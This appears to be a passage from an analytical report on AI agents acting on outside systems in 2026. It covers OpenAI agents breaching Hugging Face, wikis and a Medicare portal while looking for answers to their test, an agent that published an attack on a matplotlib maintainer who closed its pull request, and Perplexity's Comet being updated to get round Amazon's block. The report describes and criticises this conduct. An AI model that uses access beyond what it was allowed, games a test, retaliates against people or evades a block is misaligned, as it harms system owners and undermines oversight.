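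The harm was more serious than in the other three cases. Hundreds of agents reached Hugging Face's production database while looking for answers to their test, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it the most severe incident the company has seen. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face contained the damage with help from outside forensic specialists. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

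OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the fullest explanation of any of these cases, attributes the attack mainly to an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check the main findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour. Nolan reports that this assessment covered only about the week of the breach, and that the researchers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices.

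The other owners got much less than Hugging Face did. Part of the reason is surely that the breach at Hugging Face was worse, but the company also had a security team that could find the intruder and a large audience for its announcement, while the wiki's moderator had neither.

### Traces that outsiders could find

Much of what the public knows comes from people with no access to OpenAI's records. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* describes how investigators matched usernames and strings of data across websites. One of them, Andrew Yoon, found 18 previously unreported sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, lists a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which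 received almost 30 edits.

This method works only when agents leave public traces and use recognisable names, so the known cases are probably those that were easiest to find and may not be typical. If agents had signed identities, website owners could identify the operator from their own logs.

Outsiders can also see only part of each case. Cable and colleagues found three attempts to hack public data providers in May and June and no sign that any succeeded, but they cannot rule out a success that left no public record. They link two of the three attempts to OpenAI's DseWiki agents, but are not confident that the same agents sent similar requests to Library and Archives Canada.

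On 1 October, Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, listed 55 organisations whose websites it said the agents had targeted between March and September, including the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. It found that most of the data were public but that the agents had also reached staging systems, and said that public evidence could not show whether they had seen anything sensitive. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, notes that no outside expert had confirmed the findings and that the company gave little detail on how it reached them. OpenAI replied that much of the activity was routine research using public information, which may well be true for most of the 55 organisations but not for a few.

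*Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said by late September that it had contacted dozens of affected organisations. But on 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had itself found more activity by agents it attributes to OpenAI. It said the agents had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) stresses that this was not a successful hack, and that Wikimedia discovered the activity and bore the cost.

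### If most of the data were public

OpenAI reasonably argues that most of this activity was harmless. The Department of Education saw no effect on its services from more than 200,000 requests. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents had read only public information and used no credentials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, most with no known real-world harm. Some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the total is not a count of break-ins.

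"No known harm" is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because hardly anybody has looked. In August, Services Australia also knew of no harm, because it did not know about the agent. A website owner who hasn't heard about an agent's activity doesn't know which day's logs to search, and many websites delete their logs after a few weeks or months.

The figures for stolen data also leave out harm to people. The wiki's moderator lost tens of hours, even though the agents took nothing secret from the site. Mills also mentions 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents leaked online, which harmed people who had no connection with the websites. At Vanderbilt University, the agents' requests wrote one person's access key for an FBI statistics service into a public log. The FBI's figures were public, but the key's owner now needed to replace it.

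The agents also did not always stop at public data. The Medicare agent was working on an ordinary question about spending and obtained non-public files. An operator can therefore reasonably treat contacting the owner as less urgent when the data were public, but that is a poor reason not to contact the owner at all.

### Who has to tell the owner

In September, Nolan reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told her that existing US transparency laws would not cover them. Whether the access itself broke a law, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a separate question. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer.

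Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Nolan gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when.

That report goes to a regulator, so the wiki's moderator could still hear nothing. Data breach laws are not much help either, because they generally cover personal data and place the duty on the organisation that held it. In the Medicare case, they would have applied to Services Australia, if they applied to anyone.

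Australia may fill the gap. Its taskforce is examining whether the Medicare access was illegal and whether current laws are adequate. Information Age reported on 1 December that the incident had strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. A rule requiring operators to tell the system's owner within 15 days of finding out would have made OpenAI send its email at least two weeks earlier.

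OpenAI said in September that it was developing its own framework for reporting incidents. A voluntary framework could work faster than legislation, but the operator would choose the threshold for reporting. OpenAI's existing criterion left out the Institute of Health and Welfare.

### What a useful notice contains

An owner who hears from an operator has to find the activity, judge the damage, close any hole and tell anyone else affected. The four cases suggest what the notice needs for that:

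- The name of the operator and the task the agent was doing. The wiki's moderator had to treat the posts as spam without knowing either.
- Exact times, with the time zone, and the network addresses that the owner's logs will show, including those of any service in between. UNCTADstat's staff could not have found the scans by searching for OpenAI's name.
- Everything the agent read, changed or left behind, such as the test file on the Medicare server, any accounts it created and any access keys it exposed.
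- Every weakness that the agent used or tried to use, even without success.
- What the operator has not been able to check. "No evidence of access" means much more if the operator has complete logs.
- Where copies of the data are now and when the operator will delete them. The owner can secure a server but cannot remove files from OpenAI's records.
- Whether the activity has stopped, and the name of a person who can answer questions and will preserve the logs.

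The content of OpenAI's email to Services Australia was fairly good. OpenAI described the weakness, listed what the agent had read and created, said that the review had found no access to patient records, and offered a briefing and evidence. The email failed mainly because it was late and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A phone call to the agency's security team, or a message through the Australian Signals Directorate, would probably have saved a day and a half. An operator should keep trying until a person confirms receiving the notice.

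OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to give a full account. Sending two notices would allow both a full account and an early warning. The first notice needs to give only the system, the times, the addresses and the suspected weakness, which is enough for the owner to start looking. The second can follow when the investigation is complete. Both need dates, because early accounts change. For example, OpenAI later added to its description of the Hugging Face attack that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services.

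Operators risk sending website owners too many notices. With tens of thousands of episodes under review, owners will soon ignore the messages if operators report every unusual request, and small websites have nobody to read them. An immediate notice makes sense when an agent has reached non-public data, changed something or tried to break in. A periodic summary would be enough for heavy reading of public pages. The agents' first post on the wiki would have justified an immediate notice.

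## Repairs nobody asked for, from the Welchia worm to open-source patches

An agent that works with other companies' services will sometimes find a fault that the owner has missed, and it may be able to fix it without the owner's help. OpenAI's agents weren't trying to help anyone when they changed outside websites. But long before AI agents existed, people were trying to help by repairing strangers' computers.

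### A worm that installed a security patch

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through Windows computers, copying itself from one to the next without anyone's help. It got in through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch about a month earlier. A week later a second worm, called Welchia or Nachi, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted any copy of Blaster it found and tried to install Microsoft's patch, though it did not always succeed.

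The repair was the one Microsoft recommended, but Welchia did damage as it spread. Each computer it entered began searching for others, and on a large network these searches left little capacity for other traffic. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reports that some US government agencies lost their internet connections while they were still installing the patch themselves. According to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*, the worm disrupted Air Canada's reservation systems, and passengers in Vancouver queued to check in by hand. In Kentucky it interfered with state computers that handled vehicle registration, food stamps and child support.

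Welchia reached the US Navy's shore network at 3:05 pm on Monday 18 August. Reports disagree about how bad the damage was. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 PCs almost came to a standstill. Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, gave a second-hand report that three-quarters of the network was unusable. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) quotes a spokesman for EDS, the contractor that ran the network, who spoke only of "intermittent problems" with outside connections, though EDS had an interest in playing the incident down. IT World Canada reports that the Navy withdrew an early statement that the network had gone off-line. Many users did lose email and internet access, and the network's staff had to treat Welchia as an attack and distribute a fix.

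Welchia harmed the Navy's network, which Blaster had never infected. The Navy was about to install Microsoft's patch that same week, but its engineers were testing it first because earlier patches had caused trouble. Whoever wrote Welchia could not have known this, and the worm bypassed those tests.

The Navy had left a serious hole open for a month, and a hostile worm could have used it to destroy data. Captain Chris Christopher, a senior manager of the network, conceded that caution "sometimes penalizes you". That risk was a reason for the Navy to patch faster, but it didn't justify strangers doing the patching. Weaver thought the incident should end the idea of "defensive worms", and it is hard to disagree. The author of a worm can't choose which computers it enters, see what it does there or call it back. An AI agent that sends one command to one server avoids most of these problems,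 but it may have just as little information about what the owner is already doing.

### Deletions under a warrant

The FBI has deleted malware from privately owned computers on several occasions without asking the owners first. In early 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange to break into email servers and left web shells, small scripts that let them control the servers remotely. Microsoft announced the flaws on 2 March, and it and other companies released patches and detection tools, but hundreds of web shells were still on US servers at the end of the month. On 13 April the FBI sent a command through each shell that made the server delete the shell.

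A later operation removed PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government had used to steal files. Courthouse News reports that in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled the infected computers, and that French police had taken over control by July 2024. The police and the FBI could then send PlugX a command to delete itself.

The Justice Department (2021) announced the Exchange operation on the day it took place. It described the PlugX operation in January 2025, after that operation had ended.

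| | Exchange web shells | PlugX |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Hundreds of US servers | About 4,258 US computers and networks |
| Court | Southern District of Texas | Eastern District of Pennsylvania, nine warrants from August 2024 to January 2025 |
| Tests beforehand | The announcement mentions none | The FBI and its French partners confirmed that the commands worked and did not affect legitimate functions |
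| What the FBI removed | One hacking group's remaining web shells, after copying them | PlugX and the files it had created |
| What it left alone | The flaws in Exchange, and any other malware | The owner's own files |
| Notice to owners | Email from an FBI address, or through internet providers | Through internet providers |

Both operations relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the US rules of criminal procedure. A judge can normally authorise searches only in their own district, but this rule allows one judge to authorise remote searches across the country when hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts. In the Exchange affidavit (Justice Department, 2021), the FBI asked to search the servers and uninstall the web shells.

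These operations were much more careful than Welchia. The FBI's commands did not spread, and they went only to computers that already had the malware. They also removed only what hackers had put there, which no owner was likely to want, whereas Welchia altered the owner's copy of Windows. This meant that a server could still have the flaw that let the hackers in, even after its web shell was gone. The Justice Department warned owners about this and urged them to install the patches.

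The most obvious objection is that the owners did not consent. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* says they did not know beforehand. They also could not object in court, because a judge considering a warrant normally hears only from the government. With PlugX, the authorities could also delay telling the public from August until January, according to The Record. Secrecy may have kept the hackers from interfering, but deleting PlugX did not bring back any stolen files. An owner who had heard in August could have changed passwords and worked out what had been stolen.

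The owners are also hard to find. An internet address identifies a provider's customer at best, and several computers may share one. In a wider clean-up across ten countries, investigators sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* (2025). That is almost eleven per address, either because many computers shared an address or because investigators had to repeat the command.

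It is also unclear whether the rule's wording covers installing a patch. A different Justice Department affidavit quotes the rule as letting a judge authorise officers to "search" storage and to "seize or copy" information. Deleting a web shell after copying it can pass for a seizure, but installing a patch would be much harder to describe that way. If courts read the rule more broadly, the FBI could ask to make larger changes, which would be more likely to break something.

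Even so, the case for both operations is fairly strong. The owners of the Exchange servers had been warned for six weeks, and most people with PlugX on their computers did not know it was there. Without intervention, the hackers would have kept their access.

This is a poor precedent for a private company's agent, because the agent can't ask a judge for permission. If a company sent the same commands on its own initiative, it would be breaking into the servers, and an owner could sue it for computer trespass, as Delta sued CrowdStrike after its faulty update.

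### A patch that the maintainers refused

Outsiders can read open-source code and write a repair, but only the project's maintainers can add it to the official version. An outsider proposes a change in a "pull request", which the maintainers accept or close. An agent can therefore write a complete repair without changing anything that belongs to someone else.

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. It was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal because the maintainers had reserved the issue for humans. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name, and later published an apology.

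In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing it than writing the code would have taken. He wanted a beginner to learn from making the change. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the particular computer, and would not have accepted the change from anybody. Like the Navy's tests, these were reasons for leaving a known problem alone, and an outsider could easily miss them.

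A reader called John argued that the maintainers should have rejected the patch because its performance gains were poor, not because of who submitted it. That reason would have answered the agent's complaint better, but someone would have had to review the patch first. Matplotlib requires a human contributor partly to spare its volunteers that work.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. When the agent mentioned a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's configuration file also included an instruction not to back down if it was right. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

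Nobody has been able to verify this account. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. In each case, the pull request system kept the code from being changed but could not control what the agent published elsewhere. An operator who sends an agent to offer repairs should also tell it to stop when the owner says no.

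Matplotlib's rules have become more detailed since then. By late February they banned bots from posting AI-generated content in issues and pull requests, and the operating system project NuttX was voting on whether to copy the rules. Jehudi (2026) argued in that vote that the ban was too strict, because a person might write the code and use an agent to explain it to reviewers, which could help people who aren't fluent in English.

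Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now forbids agents from opening or commenting on issues or pull requests. Contributors must disclose any use of AI and fully understand what they submit. They may use AI to translate or proofread their own words, which would meet part of Jehudi's concern. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, another widely used Python project, similarly requires a human to check generated code and submit it. Both policies still allow an agent to help write a repair if a person takes responsibility for it.

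Rules that require people to disclose their use of AI depend on those people being honest. The maintainers of curl asked anyone reporting a security flaw to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it.

### When the reports are correct

curl transfers data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations. Outsiders can't change its official code, but their reports can still use up its maintainers' time.

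From 2019, curl paid rewards for reports of real security flaws. For several years, more than 15% of reports described real flaws, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent long machine-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Bans didn't help much, because people could open new accounts. curl ended the rewards in January 2026.

Then the reports got better, and by April the share that described real flaws was back to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. When someone on Mastodon asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, who posts there as bagder (2026), replied, "We changed nothing, the tooling changed."

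Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work, because they still have to confirm each real flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out which versions are affected and publish a warning. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. He was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had become worried about his hours. In July the maintainers accepted no reports so that they could rest.

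In autumn curl joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic. On 5 November the service sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described.

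Stenberg calls the reports high quality, and 41 of the 45 identified something to fix. But these figures are also a good reason not to let an agent apply its own repairs to someone else's software. A single bad patch among 45 could affect billions of installations, and the accompanying report would have described it as a security improvement. Some of the other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a human had to work out the repair. Users had never run into most of the problems, so curl lost little by taking time to check.

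### Reporting a fault privately

The usual practice for security flaws is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the owner, and they publish the details only after the owner has released a fix. Otherwise, attackers could use the flaw while users had no fix. Many finders also set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish anyway, so that the owner can't ignore the report indefinitely.

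The secrecy can be strict. An older version of curl's policy barred anyone from entering a security flaw in the public bug tracker, or from mentioning in the notes attached to a repair that it concerned security. Reports went to a handful of trusted people. Stenberg wrote that someone on the team of seven usually replied within an hour, and that assessing a report took from hours to several days.

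Since 26 October 2026, curl has kept only serious flaws private. People report minor ones in public, where anyone can help assess them and check the repair. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers a little longer to exploit minor flaws before users get the fix, but says the maintainers could not otherwise cope. Secrecy may also protect users less than it used to, since he expects that someone else with a capable AI model would have found the 45 problems if Anthropic had not.

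An agent needs instructions for handling flaws in other organisations' systems before it finds one. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to blog frequently about its work, and an agent with that instruction might publish a serious flaw before the owner had heard of it. It would be safer to tell the agent to stop testing as soon as it has enough evidence of a flaw, and to give that evidence to a person at the operator's company. That person can check it, look up the owner's rules and send one report. The agent can include a suggested repair, which the owner is free to ignore.

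The owner must also be able to receive the report. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread for almost 36 hours, and many small companies have no address for security reports.

### When a report may be too slow

The owner can often deal with an urgent flaw by working faster. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, describes a serious flaw that led the curl project to move its next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October. The maintainers kept the details secret until then, but arranged to warn paying customers and Linux distributors in advance so that each could prepare to update its own systems.

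Even the author of a program may be unable to repair someone else's copy. A large US power company asked Stenberg, curl's author, to update an old curl file that its security scanner had flagged on its Windows computers. He refused, because another application had installed the file and only that application's makers knew how they had built the file. The wrong replacement would almost certainly have crashed the application or made it unpredictable. An agent with permission to replace the file might well have done so, since the scanner's warning was correct and a newer version was freely available.

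An outsider would have a stronger case for going beyond a report in a situation like the Exchange operation, where hackers were already inside the servers, the owners had failed to act on weeks of warnings, and the FBI deleted one kind of file that no owner could want. The risk of harm is much greater if the outsider has to install or reconfigure something. If the owner has had only an hour to reply, it is far too early to conclude that nobody will act.

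In the meantime, an agent's operator can do a good deal without touching the owner's system. Suppose the online shop's agent discovers that the shop's payment company is exposing customers' card details. The shop can stop sending payments there and phone the company. If nobody answers, it can contact its bank or the national cybersecurity agency, which may know whom to call. The shop will lose some sales, but pausing payments protects customers who have not yet paid and does no other harm if the agent is wrong.

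Suppose a leak at a payment company is exposing the card details of a shop's customers, and the shop's AI agent could close it by changing a setting in the company's system. If the agent waits, thieves might copy thousands more card numbers. Many people would forgive a neighbour who broke in to turn off the water after a pipe burst, but the neighbour can see the water and knows what the tap does, while the agent can't see what else depends on the setting. The payment company's engineers would also have to work out whether the change came from a helpful stranger or from the thieves.

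Payment companies could prepare for this by letting each customer freeze its own account and stored data in an emergency, and unfreeze them later. The shop's agent could then freeze the shop's account and data at three in the morning, even if nobody at the payment company answered the phone, and the other shops could keep taking payments.

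## Amazon v. Perplexity and what terms of service can forbid

An agent that works in a customer's account has the customer's permission, and *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether it also needs permission from the company that runs the system. In that case, a federal appeals court applied the main US anti-hacking law to an AI agent for the first time. The agent shops rather than repairs things, but an online shop that gives an agent access to its account with a payment company is in much the same position as a person who gives one access to their Amazon account.

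### How Comet shops

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet. It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which a user can tell to find a toaster for under $100 and buy it. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed in support of Perplexity, explains how the parts fit together. With details from the court's opinion, the process is:

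1. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers along with the user's instructions.
3. AI models on those servers choose the next step, such as opening a product page, and send it back.
4. The Assistant carries out the step in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

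The user's password stays on their computer. After the user logs in, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the user on later visits, as it does with any other browser. Amazon therefore receives requests from the user's own computer and account. Perplexity's servers determine what to click but never contact Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant in Comet's user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to websites. According to Schwarz in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon alleges that it then learned to recognise and block Comet's traffic, that Perplexity released an update that got round the block, and that Amazon sent a letter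 demanding that Perplexity stop. Amazon sued in November 2025.

Both companies have money at stake. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, McCarthy (2026) points out that Amazon earns money from advertisements and product placement as well as from sales, and that an agent with precise instructions ignores the advertisements and placement. Yona reports in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that Amazon disputes this explanation and says it is protecting customers' accounts and the quality of their shopping. Amazon also has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which makes purchases on other retailers' websites.

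### Two permissions

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a law from 1986 that allows both criminal prosecutions and private lawsuits, and under a similar California law. To win under the part of the CFAA it relied on, Amazon has to prove five things, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists:

- Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer;
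- it did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had;
- it obtained information by doing so;
- the computer was a "protected" one, which in practice covers almost anything connected to the internet;
- the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

The Act does not define "without authorisation", so the courts have had to. Three earlier decisions matter most here.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company called Power let people see updates from several social networks on one page. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it used their data to send promotional messages. Facebook told Power to stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. Once Facebook had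 withdrawn its permission, the users' permission was not enough.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a database in exchange for money, which his department forbade. The Supreme Court held that this was not a crime under the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and had only broken a rule about his reasons for using it. Under the Court's test, liability depends on whether the gates to a system are "up or down" for a particular person. The Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts can too.

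In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit added that pages anyone can open have no access barrier. hiQ had therefore probably not broken the CFAA by copying public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney followed *Power Ventures* and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, she barred the Assistant from Amazon's website and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected there. The appeals court soon paused the order. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied the *Power Ventures* approach to AI agents.

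McCarthy calls the decision a "shockingly poor effort" because it did not discuss what is new about an agent. Power had built a competing service out of Facebook users' data, while a Comet user is still shopping at Amazon and delegates only the clicking. The judge did not consider whether the Assistant was more like a browser or a human helper, or whether the law of agency, which governs when one person may act for another, was relevant. McCarthy concedes that Amazon has real interests in preventing fraud and in knowing when software is using its customers' accounts.

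Schwarz objects more narrowly, arguing that Amazon had set conditions on access without withdrawing it, so the dispute was about a contract. Facebook's letter had told Power to stay out altogether, whereas Amazon's told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents, as Amazon's terms required. The argument depends on reading Amazon's letter alone. If Amazon had already told Perplexity that its products were not welcome, Perplexity could hardly have thought it had permission.

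### The appeals court's answer

The judges heard the appeal in June. Stockopedia quotes one of them, Eric Tung, as suggesting that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes into Amazon's computers itself. Tung added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

The court's decision of 4 August lifted the injunction on a different ground. Amazon was unlikely to prove the first item on the list, that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read this as meaning a person or a company, so the Assistant could not be the one that accessed Amazon. The court wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

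The remaining question was whether the user or Perplexity accessed Amazon. According to the law firm WSGR, the court reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, and that only the browser on the user's machine exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but the court held that these activities "by themselves" do not amount to entering Amazon's servers. It concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

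The judges did not overrule *Power Ventures*. They observed that the earlier court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook, and had focused on authorisation. Power's own systems had also caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges saw a closer parallel in a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, but neither company's servers communicated directly with the website.

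The California law defines access more broadly, to include instructing or communicating with a computer, but Amazon's claim under it failed for the same reason. The court held that this law too applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. This is the least convincing part of the decision, because Perplexity's servers determine each click and so arguably cause the requests that follow.

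The court gave two further reasons. The first was the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. In this case, if Perplexity had broken into Amazon, its users might also be guilty of helping. The second was that Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Cooley reports that Amazon relied on claims that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, and on security worries that the judges found unconvincing.

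Amazon asked a larger panel of the court's judges to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### The case for Amazon

Amazon made its best argument in the request for a rehearing. A user may tell the Assistant to "order paper towels" without naming a shop. Perplexity's models then choose Amazon, use the login saved in the browser and click through to the checkout. Amazon argued that in this case the user never chose to visit Amazon, so Perplexity made the decision to enter.

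The court's reasoning does not easily resolve this. A violation of the Act requires somebody to access the computer intentionally. The user intended to get paper towels, the Assistant is not a person, and Perplexity, on the court's view, did not access Amazon's computers. A user who has saved an Amazon password in the browser has perhaps agreed in advance to the Assistant's using it, but that is a strained reading of "intentionally". The problem is more serious for repair agents, because almost all their tasks raise it. An operator who tells an agent to get payments working again may have no idea which outside systems the agent will enter.

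Amazon can also point out that the ruling depends on where the browser runs, which hardly matters to Amazon. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers, Amazon could receive the same clicks in the same account for the same customer, but a court might well decide the case the other way.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article on the August ruling, makes this criticism from a more neutral position. He expects courts to look more and more closely at what an agent's provider does for its users. At some point the provider will cross a line and become the one who accesses the website, but the line is "undefined and currently invisible". He predicts inconsistent decisions and expensive lawsuits. He compares the case with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he understands the facts, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying tickets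 in bulk and helped them avoid Ticketmaster's blocks. By the reasoning in *Perplexity*, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. Or perhaps Amazon should beat Perplexity too, on some other legal ground.

Goldman also takes Amazon's objection seriously. Amazon said clearly that it did not want these agents, and owners need some power to refuse visitors so they can fend off attacks. But he expects owners to claim more of that power than they need.

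### The case for Perplexity

EFF welcomed the decision as a "commonsense technical interpretation" of the Act. Drawing on the steps listed above, EFF argues that if a browser's developer does not become a visitor to Amazon when the browser fills in a delivery address, it should not become one when the browser also chooses the product. The judges said EFF's account of how Comet works was the clearest they had.

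EFF's strongest argument is that if Amazon won, any website could make an ordinary tool illegal under hacking laws by sending its maker a letter. EFF's brief mentions password managers, screen readers for blind people, and the automated browsers that researchers used to find racial discrimination on Airbnb. In 2020 Facebook threatened a small company under state and federal hacking laws for making a browser that changed how Facebook looked. Companies could use such threats against competitors, and many small developers would give in because they could not afford to defend a criminal or civil case.

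EFF's second argument, that most Amazon pages are public and so under *hiQ* there is no access restriction to bypass, is weaker. It works for comparing products, but buying one requires the customer's account, and the purchases made this dispute new.

Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, agrees with the result but thinks the location of the software is a poor test, because agents are moving from users' computers to their providers' servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. Wu would have courts ask who the agent was acting for. An agent that does what its user asked would normally have the user's right of access, wherever it runs. The provider would lose that protection if it used the login for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product.

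This builds on a rule that the legal scholar Orin Kerr proposed in 2016 and repeats in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026). Under that rule, someone who borrows a login is authorised only while acting on the account holder's behalf. Kerr compares the borrower to an employee who receives a key to the boss's house to feed the pets.

Wu's test is better than one based on where the software runs, and a court could apply it to a repair agent fairly easily. But it protects the account holder from a disloyal provider and does little for the system owner. An agent can follow its operator's instructions faithfully and still overload the payment company's systems. Under Wu's rule, the company would then have to rely on contract law or tort law (the law of harm outside contracts), and Wu thinks such disputes belong there.

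### What remains undecided

The court held that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not decide whether Perplexity was authorised or whose permission an agent needs. *Power Ventures* therefore still requires permission from both the user and the computer's owner when a company does access someone else's computer. The court said that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

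They also declined to say what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant more closely. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) expects this question to matter more as agents become more independent and it gets harder to tell a user's tool from a separate service. WSGR already advises companies that make agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and other people's websites.

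Most repair agents work differently from Comet. Suppose the online shop's agent runs on the shop's own servers and calls the payment company's API with the shop's token. No separate user is involved, so the shop is plainly the one accessing the system, and it has permission as long as its token is valid. If the payment company cancels the token and tells the shop to stay out, and the agent then finds another way in, *Power Ventures* would probably apply, and the August ruling would be little help to the shop. If the agent runs on the servers of the company that supplied it, that supplier may also be accessing the payment company's system. Nobody yet knows how a court would treat the supplier.

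Courts would probably reach different conclusions about the incidents earlier in 2026. PocketOS's agent used a token that belonged to PocketOS, and Railway's API accepted it, so the access was authorised even though nobody had wanted the deletion. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal had no account holder's permission and read files that were not public. That is much closer to what the CFAA was written to punish, but a prosecutor would still have to show that a person or company intended it. John Hinderaker, another of the three judges, asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", but the court did not have to answer that question to decide the case.

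Courts have also not settled which losses count towards the $5,000 requirement. Amazon counted what it had spent on investigating Comet. *Van Buren* suggests that only technical harm, such as damaged data, should count, but Judge Chesney accepted Amazon's figure for the injunction, and the appeals court did not decide the question. A repair agent that crashes a service causes technical harm, so its operator could not use the defence that the loss was not technical.

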